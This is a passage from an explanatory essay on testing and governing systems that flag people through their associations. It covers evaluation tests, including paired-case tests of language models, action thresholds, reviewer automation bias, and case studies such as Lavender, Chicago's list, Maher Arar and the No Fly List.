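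The five tests below catch different faults. The suggested pass marks are based on the invented city, so an operator should set its own using its base rate and the action it plans to take.

### Test 1: matched twins

The tester pairs guilty people from solved cases with innocent people whose links match theirs in kind, number, approximate date and distance from a seed. It is best to use real people. If the tester has to write the files, the innocent person's file has ordinary records where the guilty person's has evidence of conduct.

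1. Train a simple model that sees only the links, and ask it to tell the guilty from their twins. If it does clearly better than guessing, the twins differ in some way that the tester overlooked and need rebuilding.
2. Mix the files and run the system with the cut-off it will have in use.
3. Count the innocent twins it flags and the guilty people it misses.

In the city, the one-link rule flags 55 hidden members and 2,900 innocent contacts. For a second check to leave at least as many members as innocent people, it can flag no more than 55 of those 2,900, or 1.9%. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a system passes if it flags none of 160 twins while flagging nearly all the guilty. If it flags only half of the guilty, the limit is halved and the test needs twice as many twins. An agency with only 20 solved cases can reach 160 by making eight twins for each, though twins of the same case are less informative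 than twins of different cases.

### Test 2: paired cases for language models

In a paired-case test, Mara's flatmate's brother is on a police list in one version of her file but not in the other. Both versions mention him in a sentence of the same length, because removing him would also shorten the file, and length can affect a model's answer.

The tester writes 300 such files about different innocent people. Many should contain little information, and some should contain a suspicious-looking coincidence, since models tend to treat coincidences as connections. The tester runs each version several times, using a fresh session each time. Guey and colleagues added randomly chosen opening and closing phrases to their emergency calls and used the same phrases in both versions, so that chance effects of wording cancelled out. They also recorded refusals separately, because a model that refuses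 to assess only one version has treated the two differently.

The tester keeps separate counts of the files where the link makes the recommendation harsher and the files where the link makes it milder. The model passes if the link alone turns none of the 300 recommendations against the person, which puts the true share below 1%. Repeating files does not enlarge the sample, because thirty runs on each of ten files give 300 answers about only ten files.

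A link carries some information, so a model may reasonably mention it or suggest checking the lease. But when threats are this rare, a link alone should not be enough for a refusal. To catch a model that approves everyone, the tester also adds a sentence about conduct to 50 of the files, for instance that Mara carried a parcel of rifle parts, and checks that the recommendation changes in nearly all of them.

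### Test 3: a placebo seed list

A tester can apply the city's check for shared contacts to a whole system by using a placebo seed list. This list replaces the suspects with ordinary people from the same streets and workplaces who have as many contacts. If the real list includes brothers, the placebo list does too. The tester then counts how many flags the system raises.

*Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction* describes a similar test, which scrambled the known links used to train the prediction programs but kept each protein's number of links. The programs performed as well as before, so they had been relying on how many partners a protein has and not on which ones.

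In the city, the placebo count gives an estimate of precision without anyone knowing who is guilty:

| Rule | Flags from the real list | Flags from a placebo list | Share of real flags left unexplained | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any link to a seed | 2,955 | About 3,000 | None | 1.9% |
| Two links, contacts scattered at random | 25 | 4 | 84% | 84% |
| Two links, a tenth of contacts shared | 285 | About 264 | 7% | 7% |

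A system that produces as many flags from a list of bakers as from a list of gang members is mostly measuring how many people its seeds know. Using nineteen placebo lists, such as the bakers, is convenient because the real list then has only a one in twenty chance of producing the most flags by luck. The system passes if the real list produces more flags than any placebo list and at least twice the placebo average, so that ordinary social ties account for no more than half of the real list's flags.

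Passing the placebo test does not prove that the extra people flagged are threats, because the police may hold more records about the real suspects' friends. The test also attaches suspicion to innocent people's contacts, so the tester has to run it on a separate copy of the data and should delete the results afterwards.

### Test 4: the same system without links

The tester removes all link data and runs the system again on the people it flagged. The data to remove includes indirect signs of a link, such as a watchlist code, the number of contacts, or the phrase "associate of" in a summary. Some programs behave oddly when fields are blank, so the tester should also train a version without link data and compare the two versions' results.

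Flags that disappear rest on association, while those that survive rest at least partly on the person's own records. The system passes if every flag that will lead to action survives, and the operator treats the others as leads at most. Mara's flag would disappear, since her file contains nothing but association. In the city, every flag from the two-link rule would disappear too, even in the version with a precision of 84%, because the rule uses only links.

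The same run can show whether the links help find threats. If the version without links finds nearly as many known threats, the operator can leave the links out and avoid the errors they cause. If it finds far fewer, the operator has a reason to keep the links for finding candidates.

### Test 5: blind investigation

The first four tests use prepared cases or count flags. Measuring precision in the real population requires investigating real people, and investigators who know that the computer has flagged someone may look harder and give that person less benefit of the doubt.

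1. Before the test, write down what findings will count as a threat, what will count as innocent, and when an investigator must stop.
2. Draw a random sample of flagged people and another of unflagged people. Take some of the unflagged from among people who also have a link to a seed, or the links will give away who was flagged.
3. Remove the scores and flags, mix the files, and give each one to two investigators who work separately.
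4. Count unresolved cases on their own, and calculate precision twice, once treating them as innocent and once as threats.

Investigators can estimate precision to within about five percentage points from a sample of 400 flagged people. If the system has flagged fewer than 400, they can check everyone it flagged. The system passes if the low end of the estimated range is above the minimum precision the operator set for the planned action.

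The unflagged sample measures what the system misses, but it is less useful when the base rate is low. In the table of bank accounts based on Project Hertha, 10,080 of the 1,782,000 unflagged accounts were illicit. A random 3,000 would contain about 17 of them, which would put recall between 33% and 57%, compared with the true figure of 44%. In the city, 3,000 random residents would probably include no hidden members. Even then, by the 3 ÷ n rule, there could be up to 1,000 hidden members, ten times the size of the whole group.

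For very rare threats, the operator has to admit that recall is unknown. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off would find some of the missed cases, but the tester would need to weight the results back to the whole population. Investigating unflagged people also intrudes on their privacy, so investigators should use only records they may lawfully open and keep nothing about the unflagged people they clear.

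### A one-page report

Results are easier to trust when the tester commits to the method in advance. Chen and colleagues fixed their code, main models and five hypotheses before opening the data on the original test organisations. They also recorded that they expected two of the hypotheses to fail, and both did. A buyer can ask a vendor to do the same and to deposit a dated copy of the plan with someone independent.

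The template below fits on one page. The right-hand column uses the SKYNET slides as an example to show how much an impressively low error rate can leave out.

| Item | What to report | SKYNET, June 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Name, version and date of the test | Random forest, two sets of training data |
| Use | Lead, evidence or automatic action | Finding phones similar to couriers'; next step not stated |
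| Population | Who will face the system, how many, and the base rate | 55 million phones; number of couriers not stated |
| Known threats | How many, and who confirmed them | 7 courier phones |
| Known innocents | How many, how chosen, and who checked them | 100,000 random phones, assumed innocent |
| Split | By network, place or period, and the date of the seed list | One courier phone held back at a time; no split by group |
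| Cut-off | The score that triggers a flag, and when the tester fixed it | Whatever score missed half of the couriers |
| Four counts | Threats flagged and missed, innocents flagged and passed | About half of 7 found; 180 or 8 innocents flagged |
| False positive rate | The rate, its upper limit, and the worst result for any group | 0.18% or 0.008%; no limits or groups |
| Recall | The rate and its range, or "unknown" | 50% by choice; range not stated |
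| Flags in use | Expected flags and precision in the real population | Not stated; the rates imply 99,000 or 4,400 wrong flags |
| Five tests | Result and pass mark for each | None reported |
| Problems | Failed tests, excluded cases and changes of plan | Not stated |
| Responsibility | Who ran the test, who paid, and when it expires | The agency itself; no expiry date |

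## Deciding what a flag permits

If a test finds that 20% of a system's flags are correct, that precision may be plenty for opening a file but far too low for arresting someone. The precision an action needs depends on how much good the action does when the flagged person is a threat and how much harm it does when the person is innocent.

Call the gain B and the cost C, and let p be the probability that the person is a threat. On average, acting gains pB and costs (1 − p)C, so it does more good than harm only if

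p > C ÷ (B + C)

If the gain from a correct flag equals the harm from a wrong one, the threshold is 50%. If the gain is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) mentions a study that used a 50% threshold to identify problem police officers. That choice implies that missing a bad officer is exactly as harmful as flagging a good one, though people whom a bad officer has beaten might consider the miss worse.

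In the invented city, a link to a known member gives a precision of 1.9%, or about 53 innocent people for every member. Acting on that flag makes sense only if the gain is more than 53 times the cost. The values in this table are also invented, with the gain from detaining a real member set at 100:

| Action | Gain if the person is a threat | Cost if innocent | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the action above |
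|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look again at records already held | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Interview | 80 | 4 | 5% | 12% |
| Detain | 100 | 60 | 38% | 74% |

At 1.9%, the flag justifies a second look at the records and nothing more.

The last column matters because an interview may achieve most of what a detention would. Detaining someone instead adds only 20 to the gain if the flag is right but 56 to the harm if it is wrong, so the threshold rises to 74%. Suppose the second look includes the 99% test of conduct, which raised precision to 65%. Detention then has an average value of 44, which is better than doing nothing, but an interview has an average value of 51, so the police should interview.

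B is what the action achieves, which agencies can easily confuse with the size of the feared attack. If detaining a courier would not delay a bombing, the gain is small however many people the bomb would kill. C includes the innocent person's lost time and the effect on their family and on neighbours who may stop talking to the police. For p, the operator should use the low end of the range found in testing, and a separate figure for any group the system often gets wrong.

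Few agencies can estimate B and C reliably, but they can write down the ratio they are assuming, and a senior official should have to sign it. An agency that detains flagged people who each have a 1.9% chance of being members is assuming that catching one member is worth detaining 53 innocent people.

### A ladder of actions

The threshold needs a second safeguard because p is often a guess. The ladder below lists the actions from mildest to most severe, with the evidence of conduct each requires.

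| Action | Evidence of conduct required | What it could mean for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | None | An analyst reads the lease and other records the agency already holds |
| Ask | None, but she can decline without a penalty | A vetting officer asks who lives in the flat |
| Restrict | A checked record of something she did that fits the suspected offence | She stays out of secure areas for two weeks while the agency finishes its checks |
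| Report | The same, with its source and any innocent explanation attached | The agency tells the police what she did |
| Detain | Enough to meet the legal standard for arrest with every link crossed out | Police arrest her for carrying rifle parts |
| Use force | Her own actions create an immediate danger, and an officer has just confirmed who she is | Police stop her as she raises a rifle |

Reporting ranks above restricting because it is harder to undo. The airport can let Mara back into a secure area with one phone call, but a report puts her name into databases the airport does not control.

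Whether a flag permits an action should depend on the harm the action does, whatever the operator calls it. Blocking a discount on cooking oil for an hour is called a restriction, but it harms the customer less than many interviews would. Freezing the account that receives someone's wages can cause them to lose their home.

Links alone should never take a person beyond the first two actions. When an operator is considering a restriction, a link can still count, but only alongside conduct that someone has found. Links are worth considering because the 99% test has a precision of 0.8% among all residents and 65% among the contacts of known members.

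Sometimes this rule forbids an action that the threshold allows. If innocent contacts are scattered at random, flags based on two links have a precision of 84%, which is above the 74% needed for detention. But precision falls to 7% if a tenth of the innocent contacts know two seeds, so an agency that relied on the 84% would be detaining people based on an assumption about how innocent contacts are distributed.

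### When there is no time

The rule is hardest to defend when an attack is imminent. Suppose the police learn that one of the 80 hidden members will bomb a station tomorrow. If they detain all 2,955 contacts of the known members tonight, they have a 69% chance of holding the bomber. Jailing 2,900 innocent people for a day is a serious harm, but most people would probably accept it to save hundreds of lives.

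But the police would do better to spend the night checking the records of all 2,955 people. At ten minutes each, this takes about 490 hours, or roughly ten hours for 50 analysts. If the check is as good as the 99% test, it leaves 83 people to question or keep away from the station, 54 of whom are members. The chance that the bomber is among the 83 is 67.5%, only about one percentage point lower than with mass detention, and the police don't have to find cells for 2,955 people. Urgency is a reason to bring in more analysts and to impose a restriction that expires the next day.

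The calculation assumes that the records reveal something. With a poor test of conduct, or no records at all, mass detention would have a real advantage, and following the rule could lead to deaths. It is still the better rule in general, because officials can't reliably tell such nights from false alarms. The formula will justify almost anything if B is large enough. If B were 12,500 times the cost, for example, it would justify detaining residents at random.

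### Parents who used the wrong agency

In a case known as CAF 11, Dutch tax officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of helping parents to cheat. In 2014, they stopped the childcare benefits of parents who used the agency, before establishing what each family had done. Later inquiries found that the officials had assumed 80% of the parents were guilty. The Dutch National Ombudsman (2017), in *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

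The agency was the seed, and every family was one hop away. Even if the 80% had been right, about 46 of the 232 families would have been innocent. Under the formula, the officials could have stopped the payments only if the harm to an innocent family was less than four times the gain from stopping payments to a guilty one. That harm can be large even if the state repays the money later, because a parent who can't pay for childcare this month may have to give up work.

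Stopping payments early also gained little. The officials could have kept paying while they asked each family for its contract and proof of payment, then recovered the money from those who had cheated. They would have risked only a few months of benefits that some guilty families might never repay.

The 80% figure was also an assumption, which officials could have tested by examining 20 randomly chosen families. If 80% of the parents were guilty, the chance of finding ten or fewer guilty families would be about 0.3%, so such a result would have shown that the assumption was badly wrong. The wider benefits scandal, which harmed tens of thousands of families, brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

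### Chicago's list of likely victims

In March 2013, Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List intended to reduce gun violence. The first version of the model used joint arrests to link people, as the gunshot-network study did. It counted the homicide victims one and two hops away from each person and gave recent links more weight. Police staff then made changes, so the people listed were not simply those with the highest scores.

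Those changes made an evaluation possible, because some people with high scores never reached the list, either because their district had many others like them or because staff left them off. Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared the 426 with people who had similar scores, ages and arrest records. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and weighted them to resemble the people on the list. After weighting, the comparison group carried about as much statistical information as 273 people. They then compared outcomes for the two groups over the following year.

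Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's risk of being shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell after the list began, but they had already been falling. When the researchers treated one of the preceding months as the list's start, they found a similar drop.

The list did affect dealings with the police. People on it were 39% more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded interaction with officers, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest figure is based on only 9 people from the list and 5 from the matched group, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.7. The police told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, which probably explains the difference in arrests.

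These arrests may have been correct, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may have improved justice by identifying more of the shooters. But their study counted arrests, not convictions, and officers who look for suspects on a list will tend to find them there. The model had also predicted who would be killed, not who would shoot, so it did not distinguish dangerous people from likely victims.

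Its predictions were weak in any case. Only three of the 426 people on the list, or 0.7%, were killed within a year, although that is about twice the rate among other people with links to homicide victims and 233 times the rate among residents without a criminal record. The list also missed 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims. Later versions apparently did better. According to the model's developers, 29% of the 400 people whom a later version ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

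The pilot offered little to the people it identified. Commanders received no specific instructions on what to do, and 69% of the police management presentations researchers observed did not mention the list. If an action prevents no violence, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, so even a perfect prediction would not justify it.

### Offering help instead

The same data could justify an offer of help. Of the 426 people, 29 (6.8%) were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. If a support program reduced that risk by a fifth, about 75 people would have to take part for a year to prevent one such outcome. The other 74 would have received job advice or counselling they might not have needed. Saunders and colleagues point out that false positives matter less when the treatment is harmless and cheap.

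There is some evidence that such programs work. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, cites a review of two dozen evaluations of focused deterrence, which combines a direct warning to high-risk people with offers of social services. Most of the programs clearly reduced violence. But Saunders and colleagues note that police and community workers chose the participants by hand, and that nearly all the studies measured crime in the area instead of following the participants. The results may not be as good for people chosen by an algorithm from arrest records.

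An offer of help is harmless only if it stays separate from policing. A visit from an officer with a list may feel like a threat and make neighbours suspicious. The organisation offering help should keep the names to itself, let people refuse without consequences, and never tell investigators who turned up. Otherwise the most vulnerable people in the network take a risk by accepting.

### Checking airline passengers

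Agencies usually defend a weak flag by promising that a human will review it. Such review can reject a great many flags, as it has in European passenger screening. EU governments automatically compare airline bookings with police databases and preset criteria, and a person must check every match, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice limited these powers to what is strictly necessary. The Court noted that individual review found at least five out of six people picked out by the automated checks to be wrongly identified.

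EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, from a network of digital rights groups, argues that this figure alone should have shown that the analysis is unsuitable. That goes too far if a match only leads an official to open a file. A precision of one in six is about nine times that of the one-link rule in the city. But it may overstate how many threats the checks find, since a match that survives review may show only that the passenger is the person in the database. One in six is far too low to justify stopping someone at the gate before the review.

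The Court also set conditions for the reviewers. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, cites a duty on governments to lay down clear, precise and objective criteria for checking a match. Another part of the judgment rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention or review. This makes sense, because a reviewer can't check whether a passenger meets a criterion if the program has changed it without their knowledge. EU Reporter summarised this part as a ban on machine learning in this field, which is broader than the judgment's wording.

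The seriousness of the offence matters too. The EDPB (2025), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, stressed in a statement on applying the judgment that governments may use the system only for terrorism and serious crime connected with air travel. The formula supports such a limit, since a 17% chance that a passenger is planning a bombing may justify questions that the same chance of an unpaid fine does not.

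### Twenty seconds per target

Review in Gaza was reportedly very different. Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine, *'Lavender'*, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

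Lavender reportedly gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how closely they resembled known militants. Its exact inputs are secret, but a book by the head of the Israeli intelligence unit that developed it describes a very similar machine, which could raise a person's score for sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or for repeatedly changing phones (Human Rights Watch, 2024). According to *'Lavender'* (2024), Transcend's reprint of the investigation, the people Lavender marked by mistake included militants' relatives, police officers, civil defence workers and men who had been given a militant's old phone.

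The officers also said that the system made errors in about 10% of cases. According to the reprint, that figure came from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The 10% is therefore the share of flags that were wrong, or one minus precision. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 flags would be wrong.

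The 10% figure can't be the false positive rate, because Gaza had about 2.3 million residents and wrongly flagging 10% of the innocent ones would have produced more than 220,000 names. It also can't be the miss rate, because a sample of marked people includes nobody the system missed.

Even as a share of flags, the 10% may be too low. With a sample of 300 people, the true figure could be between 7% and 14%. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also employed police officers and clerks, whereas the system was supposed to find members of armed wings. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) cites pre-war estimates of about 25,000 to 30,000 people in Hamas's military wing. If 90% of the 37,000 were fighters, there would be 33,300 of them, more than the whole estimated force. Fighters from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group that Lavender also covered, could make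 up the difference, but only if the system had missed hardly anyone.

The figure also applies only to the score threshold for a flag when the staff took the sample. One officer said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. Lowering the threshold adds people the system is less sure about, so precision probably fell.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. Under its rules, being in the database can't be the sole basis for targeting someone. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. In an earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

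That last denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which, according to Human Rights Watch, a senior officer in the same intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. But the presentation does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the results during the war. The public evidence on that is mostly anonymous testimony, which Fortune (2024) said it could not verify. The 2026 film NAZA draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not fully independent confirmation. The military responded that the film used evidence from staff who were not fully qualified to testify (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used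 Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*).

The two sides disagree about what analysts did. Logs could settle much of this disagreement by showing how long each review took, which records the analyst opened, and how many suggestions analysts rejected. The military's statement describes the required steps in detail but includes none of this information.

If the officers' account is right, the review checked only that the target was male, so it could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman. It could not protect a civilian man with a militant's old phone. Under the laws of war, armed forces may attack members of an organised armed group even when they are not fighting, but they must presume that a person is a civilian until evidence shows otherwise. A score based on chat groups and phone habits, with an error rate of one in ten, is reason for an analyst to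 look further, but it is far from enough to justify killing a man at home with his family, where a strike can kill many innocent people even if he was correctly identified.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that hurried reviews probably result from fatigue, pressure to approve targets, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. This bias can be strong even among experts. In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

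It helps to let people judge a case before they see the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked participants to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice did more damage when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards.

But it does not solve the problem. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people identify enemies and civilians in a simulation. After each choice, a robot gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially. They had only glimpsed the images and could not look again, so they had more reason to doubt themselves than an official who can reopen a lease. None of these experiments involved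 real suspects, but they give good reason to doubt that a human signature alone makes a flag safe.

### What a working review needs

The reviewer should first see the records without the score, the flag or the list status, and write down what the person did and which action that conduct supports. The screen should show the system's result only after that. A reviewer who then changes the answer should have to name the record that justifies the change, and a high score does not count as a record.

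Reviewers also need enough time for each flag, so operators have to limit the number of flags. One person can get through 37,000 files in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but at half an hour each, the same files would take 20 analysts nearly four months of eight-hour days. An operator with ten reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on half-hour reviews should set the system to raise no more than 120 flags a day. Any extra flags should wait, and nobody should act on them until they are reviewed.

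Reviewers should be able to close a case without a manager's permission, and the system should not raise it again unless there is new evidence of conduct. Managers must not set quotas for approvals. One officer Abraham interviewed said that commanders had shouted at them to bring more targets, and a careful reviewer probably would not have lasted long under that pressure.

Finally, the operator should track how often each reviewer rejects a flag and compare this rate with the share of false flags found in testing. After the 99% test in the city, 29 of the 83 people flagged are innocent, so reviewers should reject about 35% of the files. If they reject 2%, they are approving innocent people. These totals matter because examining strikes one at a time shows almost nothing about the overall result when a system produces thousands of targets, as Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed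 to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*.

A reviewer who rejects 35% of files at random would also match the expected rate. The operator can detect this by mixing in test files with known answers, including matched twins. The operator should make sure that no action can follow from these files. If a reviewer approves none of 60 innocent test files, the 3 ÷ n rule puts their rate of wrongful approvals below 5%. The reviewer should also approve nearly all the guilty test files. If reviewers start to fail these tests, the operator should limit the system to the first two actions on the ladder until the reviewers pass again.

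## Notifying people and correcting mistakes

Even a careful reviewer will approve a flag on an innocent person if the file is wrong. The flagged person could often point out the mistake but usually doesn't know the file exists. Other agencies may also already hold copies. The case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, shows how much a link can change as it passes from one agency to another.

### From a café in Ottawa to a prison in Syria

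On 12 October 2001, Canadian police watched Arar meet Abdullah Almalki at Mango's Café in Ottawa. The two men walked in the rain and talked for 20 minutes. Almalki was the main subject of Project A-O Canada, an investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which suspected him of ties to al-Qaeda. The officers then obtained Arar's rental application and found that he had named Almalki as his emergency contact.

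According to the Arar Commission's public inquiry report, *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006), the police had good reason to look into both facts. They wanted to interview Arar as a witness and never considered him a suspect. But on 26 September 2002 American officials detained him at a New York airport. Eleven days later they ruled that he was a member of al-Qaeda, and the next day they flew him to Jordan, from where he was driven to Syria. Syrian military intelligence tortured him, and Syria held him for nearly a year. No country ever charged him with an offence, and none had charged Almalki when the inquiry reported.

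The RCMP's messages to the Americans went wrong in several ways, and a simple check could have caught each mistake:

| Transfer | What the police passed on | What they had | Check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001, request for a US border alert | Arar and his wife were "Islamic Extremist individuals suspected of being linked to the Al Qaeda terrorist movement" | A meeting and a rental form for him, and nothing for her | Write one sentence about what each person did |
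| Interview notes | Almalki's brother said that the two men did business together | The brother had said he wasn't sure | Read the note back to the witness |
| April 2002, three CDs | The investigation's entire database | Records that nobody had screened | Check each record's relevance and reliability, and attach limits on its use |
| May 2002, presentation | Arar had refused an interview | He had agreed, on conditions his lawyer recommended | Attach his actual reply |
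| 26 September 2002, fax to the FBI | Arar was near Washington on September 11, and "suddenly" left Canada soon after declining an interview | He was not near Washington, and he left five months after the request | Compare each date with its source |
| 4 October 2002, fax | The police could not link Arar to al-Qaeda | This was accurate | Withdraw every earlier statement that it contradicted |

The last fax was the best chance to stop the process. It was accurate and included a caveat, a written limit on how the recipient may use the information. But the police did not retract the "Islamic Extremist" label or extend the caveat to what they had already sent. RCMP policy required caveats on everything, but the project's managers believed that "caveats were down" after September 11. The Arar Commission acknowledged that a caveat can't rule out misuse, but said it should significantly reduce the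 risk.

American officials declined to testify, and part of their removal order is secret, so the inquiry could not establish exactly why they sent Arar to Syria. It concluded that they had very likely relied on the Canadian information. It found no evidence that Canadian officials took part in the decision.

The suspicion then returned to Canada. The foreign ministry gave the police and the intelligence service a summary of a statement Arar had made in Syrian custody, without warning them that it was probably a product of torture. Some officials became more suspicious of him as a result. Suspicion had passed around a loop of three governments and grown, as it can when belief propagation runs on a loop of friends.

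Arar's wife, Monia Mazigh, was two hops from Almalki, and the police had no information linking her to him. Customs officers still entered her and the couple's children in a database of possible border risks. The United States later refused repeated Canadian requests to take Arar off its watchlist, according to IRPP's *Arar*.

### A form filled in backwards

A mistake can also persist after the agency that made it has corrected it. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a watchlist form for Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. He accidentally put her on the No Fly List by ticking the boxes in the opposite way to the instructions. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport on 2 January 2005. Officials quickly removed her from the list, but the State Department revoked her visa at the end of the month.

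*Rahinah Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes the e-mails behind that decision. One official wrote that there was no practical way to find out why the FBI had opened investigations in a stack of visa cases, including Ibrahim's, so the department would treat the fact that an investigation had been opened as a sign that the person might be ineligible. Another official guessed that Ibrahim could probably have a visa, but explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later".

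In 2006 the government decided that Ibrahim did not meet the standard for the watchlist. Three years later a consular officer refused her a visa and wrote "Terrorist" beside the legal provision on the form. That provision has nine grounds, one of which covers the spouse or child of someone who is barred, so she could not tell whether the government was accusing her of anything she had done. The FBI agent learned of his mistake only eight years later, when her lawyers questioned him. The government had met her requests for evidence with "stubborn opposition at every turn", in the words of a later appeal ruling reproduced by the U.S. Department of Justice.

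The judge thought she had good reason to suspect that the form had caused all her later troubles, but he did not find that it had. The central watchlist fed at least eight others, including lists used by Canada and Australia, and correcting the central entry did not automatically correct the copies. He compared the result to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He ordered the government to search every database, delete or correct the entry, and confirm under oath that it had done so.

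A mistake can persist if even a few recipients fail to correct it. If eight agencies each apply a correction 95% of the time, the chance that all eight do so is only 66%. If each has also passed the entry to five others, there are 48 copies, and at the same rate the chance that all are corrected falls to about 9%.

### What a listed person can find out

Travellers can complain to the US government through the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). For years, the government would not tell them in its replies whether they were on the No Fly List. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon ruled that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, and the government revised the program in 2015.

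Judge Pillard (2026), in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, describes the current steps for US citizens and permanent residents:

1. The government tells the traveller whether they are on the No Fly List.
2. If they are and they ask for more information, it sends an unclassified summary of the evidence and invites a reply.
3. The Threat Screening Center, which keeps the watchlist, reviews the reply and either removes the person from the No Fly List or recommends keeping them on it.
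4. If the center recommends keeping them, the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision, which the person can challenge in an appeals court.

People on the wider watchlist but not the No Fly List still get what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas called a "cryptic statement" that the government has made any necessary corrections. MLFA, a legal fund for American Muslims, says that in another case the government's lawyer suggested that a family could book another trip to find out whether they were still listed.

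Few people get as far as receiving a summary. GAO found that nine people asked why they were on the No Fly List between December 2021 and September 2023. One moved to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open at the end of that period. One person took an appeal to the final stage and stayed on the list.

A specific summary of the government's concerns can help a person respond effectively. The government told a man named Tarhuni that it was concerned about the nature and purpose of his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He replied with a detailed account of what he had done there, and the government removed him from the list. By contrast, Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez describe a man who learned only that he had travelled to a particular country in a particular year. He could hardly dispute that, and he could not know what else to explain.

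Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen, received a summary citing his "association with a known terrorist organization" and doubts about his candor in a 2012 FBI interview, when he was 16 or 17. He denied any such association. In April 2026 the appeals court upheld the decision after reading the secret evidence, which neither he nor his lawyer could see. The judges stressed that they defer heavily to the government on national security.

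Henderson and Pillard, two judges on the same panel, disagreed in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* (2026) about whether Khalid could challenge his place on the wider watchlist in a lower court. Henderson, writing for the majority, held that he could not while the No Fly order stood, because removing him from the watchlist would cancel that order, which only an appeals court may do. But an appeals court that reviews the order has no power over the center that keeps the watchlist. *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (Papers, Please!, 2026) argued that the two rulings denied him any meaningful review. That is slightly too strong, since three judges did examine the evidence, but nobody who had seen it argued for him.

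People who have left the No Fly List now have a better chance in court. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that FBI agents had threatened to keep him on the list unless he informed on fellow Muslims. The government removed him and argued that this ended his case. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had promised only not to relist him on "currently available information" (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*). The Court noted, in a passage quoted by National Review, that this promise would not stop the government from relisting him for attending a particular mosque in future. In August 2025, Judge Rushing (2025) applied the ruling to revive the No Fly claims of Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran. Long can also contest his place on the wider watchlist because he says he was denied a credential he needed to work as a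 truck driver, according to Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran’s Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025).

These cases concern the right to sue. None of them establishes that anyone was wrongly listed.

### How much has to stay secret

The government's main argument against notification is that people who learn they are on the list can change their behaviour, avoid detection and destroy evidence. Giving reasons can also expose an informant or a tapped phone. Telling only innocent people their status wouldn't solve this, because everyone else could infer theirs from the silence. A terrorist group could have all its members apply, then choose someone who received a clearance letter to carry out an operation.

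The argument for secrecy is strongest before the government has taken any action. The judge in Ibrahim's case accepted it at that stage and rejected her lawyers' demand for a hearing before listing. Once an airline has turned someone away, that person already suspects they are listed, so secrecy can protect only the reasons. In Ibrahim's case, the reason was that an agent had ticked the wrong boxes, which revealed no useful source or method.

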